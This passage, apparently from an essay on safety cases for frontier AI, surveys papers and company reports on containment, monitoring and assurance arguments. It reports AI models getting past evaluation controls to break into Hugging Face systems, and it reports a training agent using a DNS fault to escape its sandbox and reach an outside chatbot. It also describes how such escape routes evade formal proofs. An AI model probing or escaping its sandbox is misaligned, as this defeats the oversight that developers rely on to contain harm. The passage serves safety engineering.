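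*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues more broadly that developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan draw on older safety-critical industries to rethink the foundations of safety cases.

Developers have since found it much harder to make arguments from inability about cyberattacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls isolating them during a security evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers of models capable of such attacks now have to argue from containment, monitoring or the model's behaviour.

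For agents, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that neither tests nor a single layer of enforcement can be enough. Nobody can list every possible failure at design time, so tests will miss some. In one benchmark the paper cites, none of 16 agents had a safety score above 60%, and they scored much lower on what they did (30.4%) than on what they said (68.4%). The paper proposes assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component's guarantee holds if certain assumptions are true, and other components have to make them true. Paul's case has the same structure, except that Lena and Ines are among the components.

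OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models become more complex in unexpected ways with each new level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to release. A model and its safeguards must pass a review before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence is insufficient.

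The four protections in that report are alignment training, sandboxing, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. The evidence for them comes mainly from tests, attempted break-ins by OpenAI's own models, and human reviews. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment training alone can yet prevent harm.

A proof would fit best under the sandboxing claim, since "no training job can reach the internet" is a definite statement about permissions. Such a proof would have needed to cover the settings for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a fault in those settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a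 half hours. OpenAI then added two independent layers of blocking, and it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

If the formal model had left out DNS, a policy prover could have shown that the firewall rules let no web request out, and the questions would still have reached the chatbot. An assurance case would list "the model includes every route out of the sandbox" as a separate claim. The evidence for it would have to come from people and programs that keep looking for another route.
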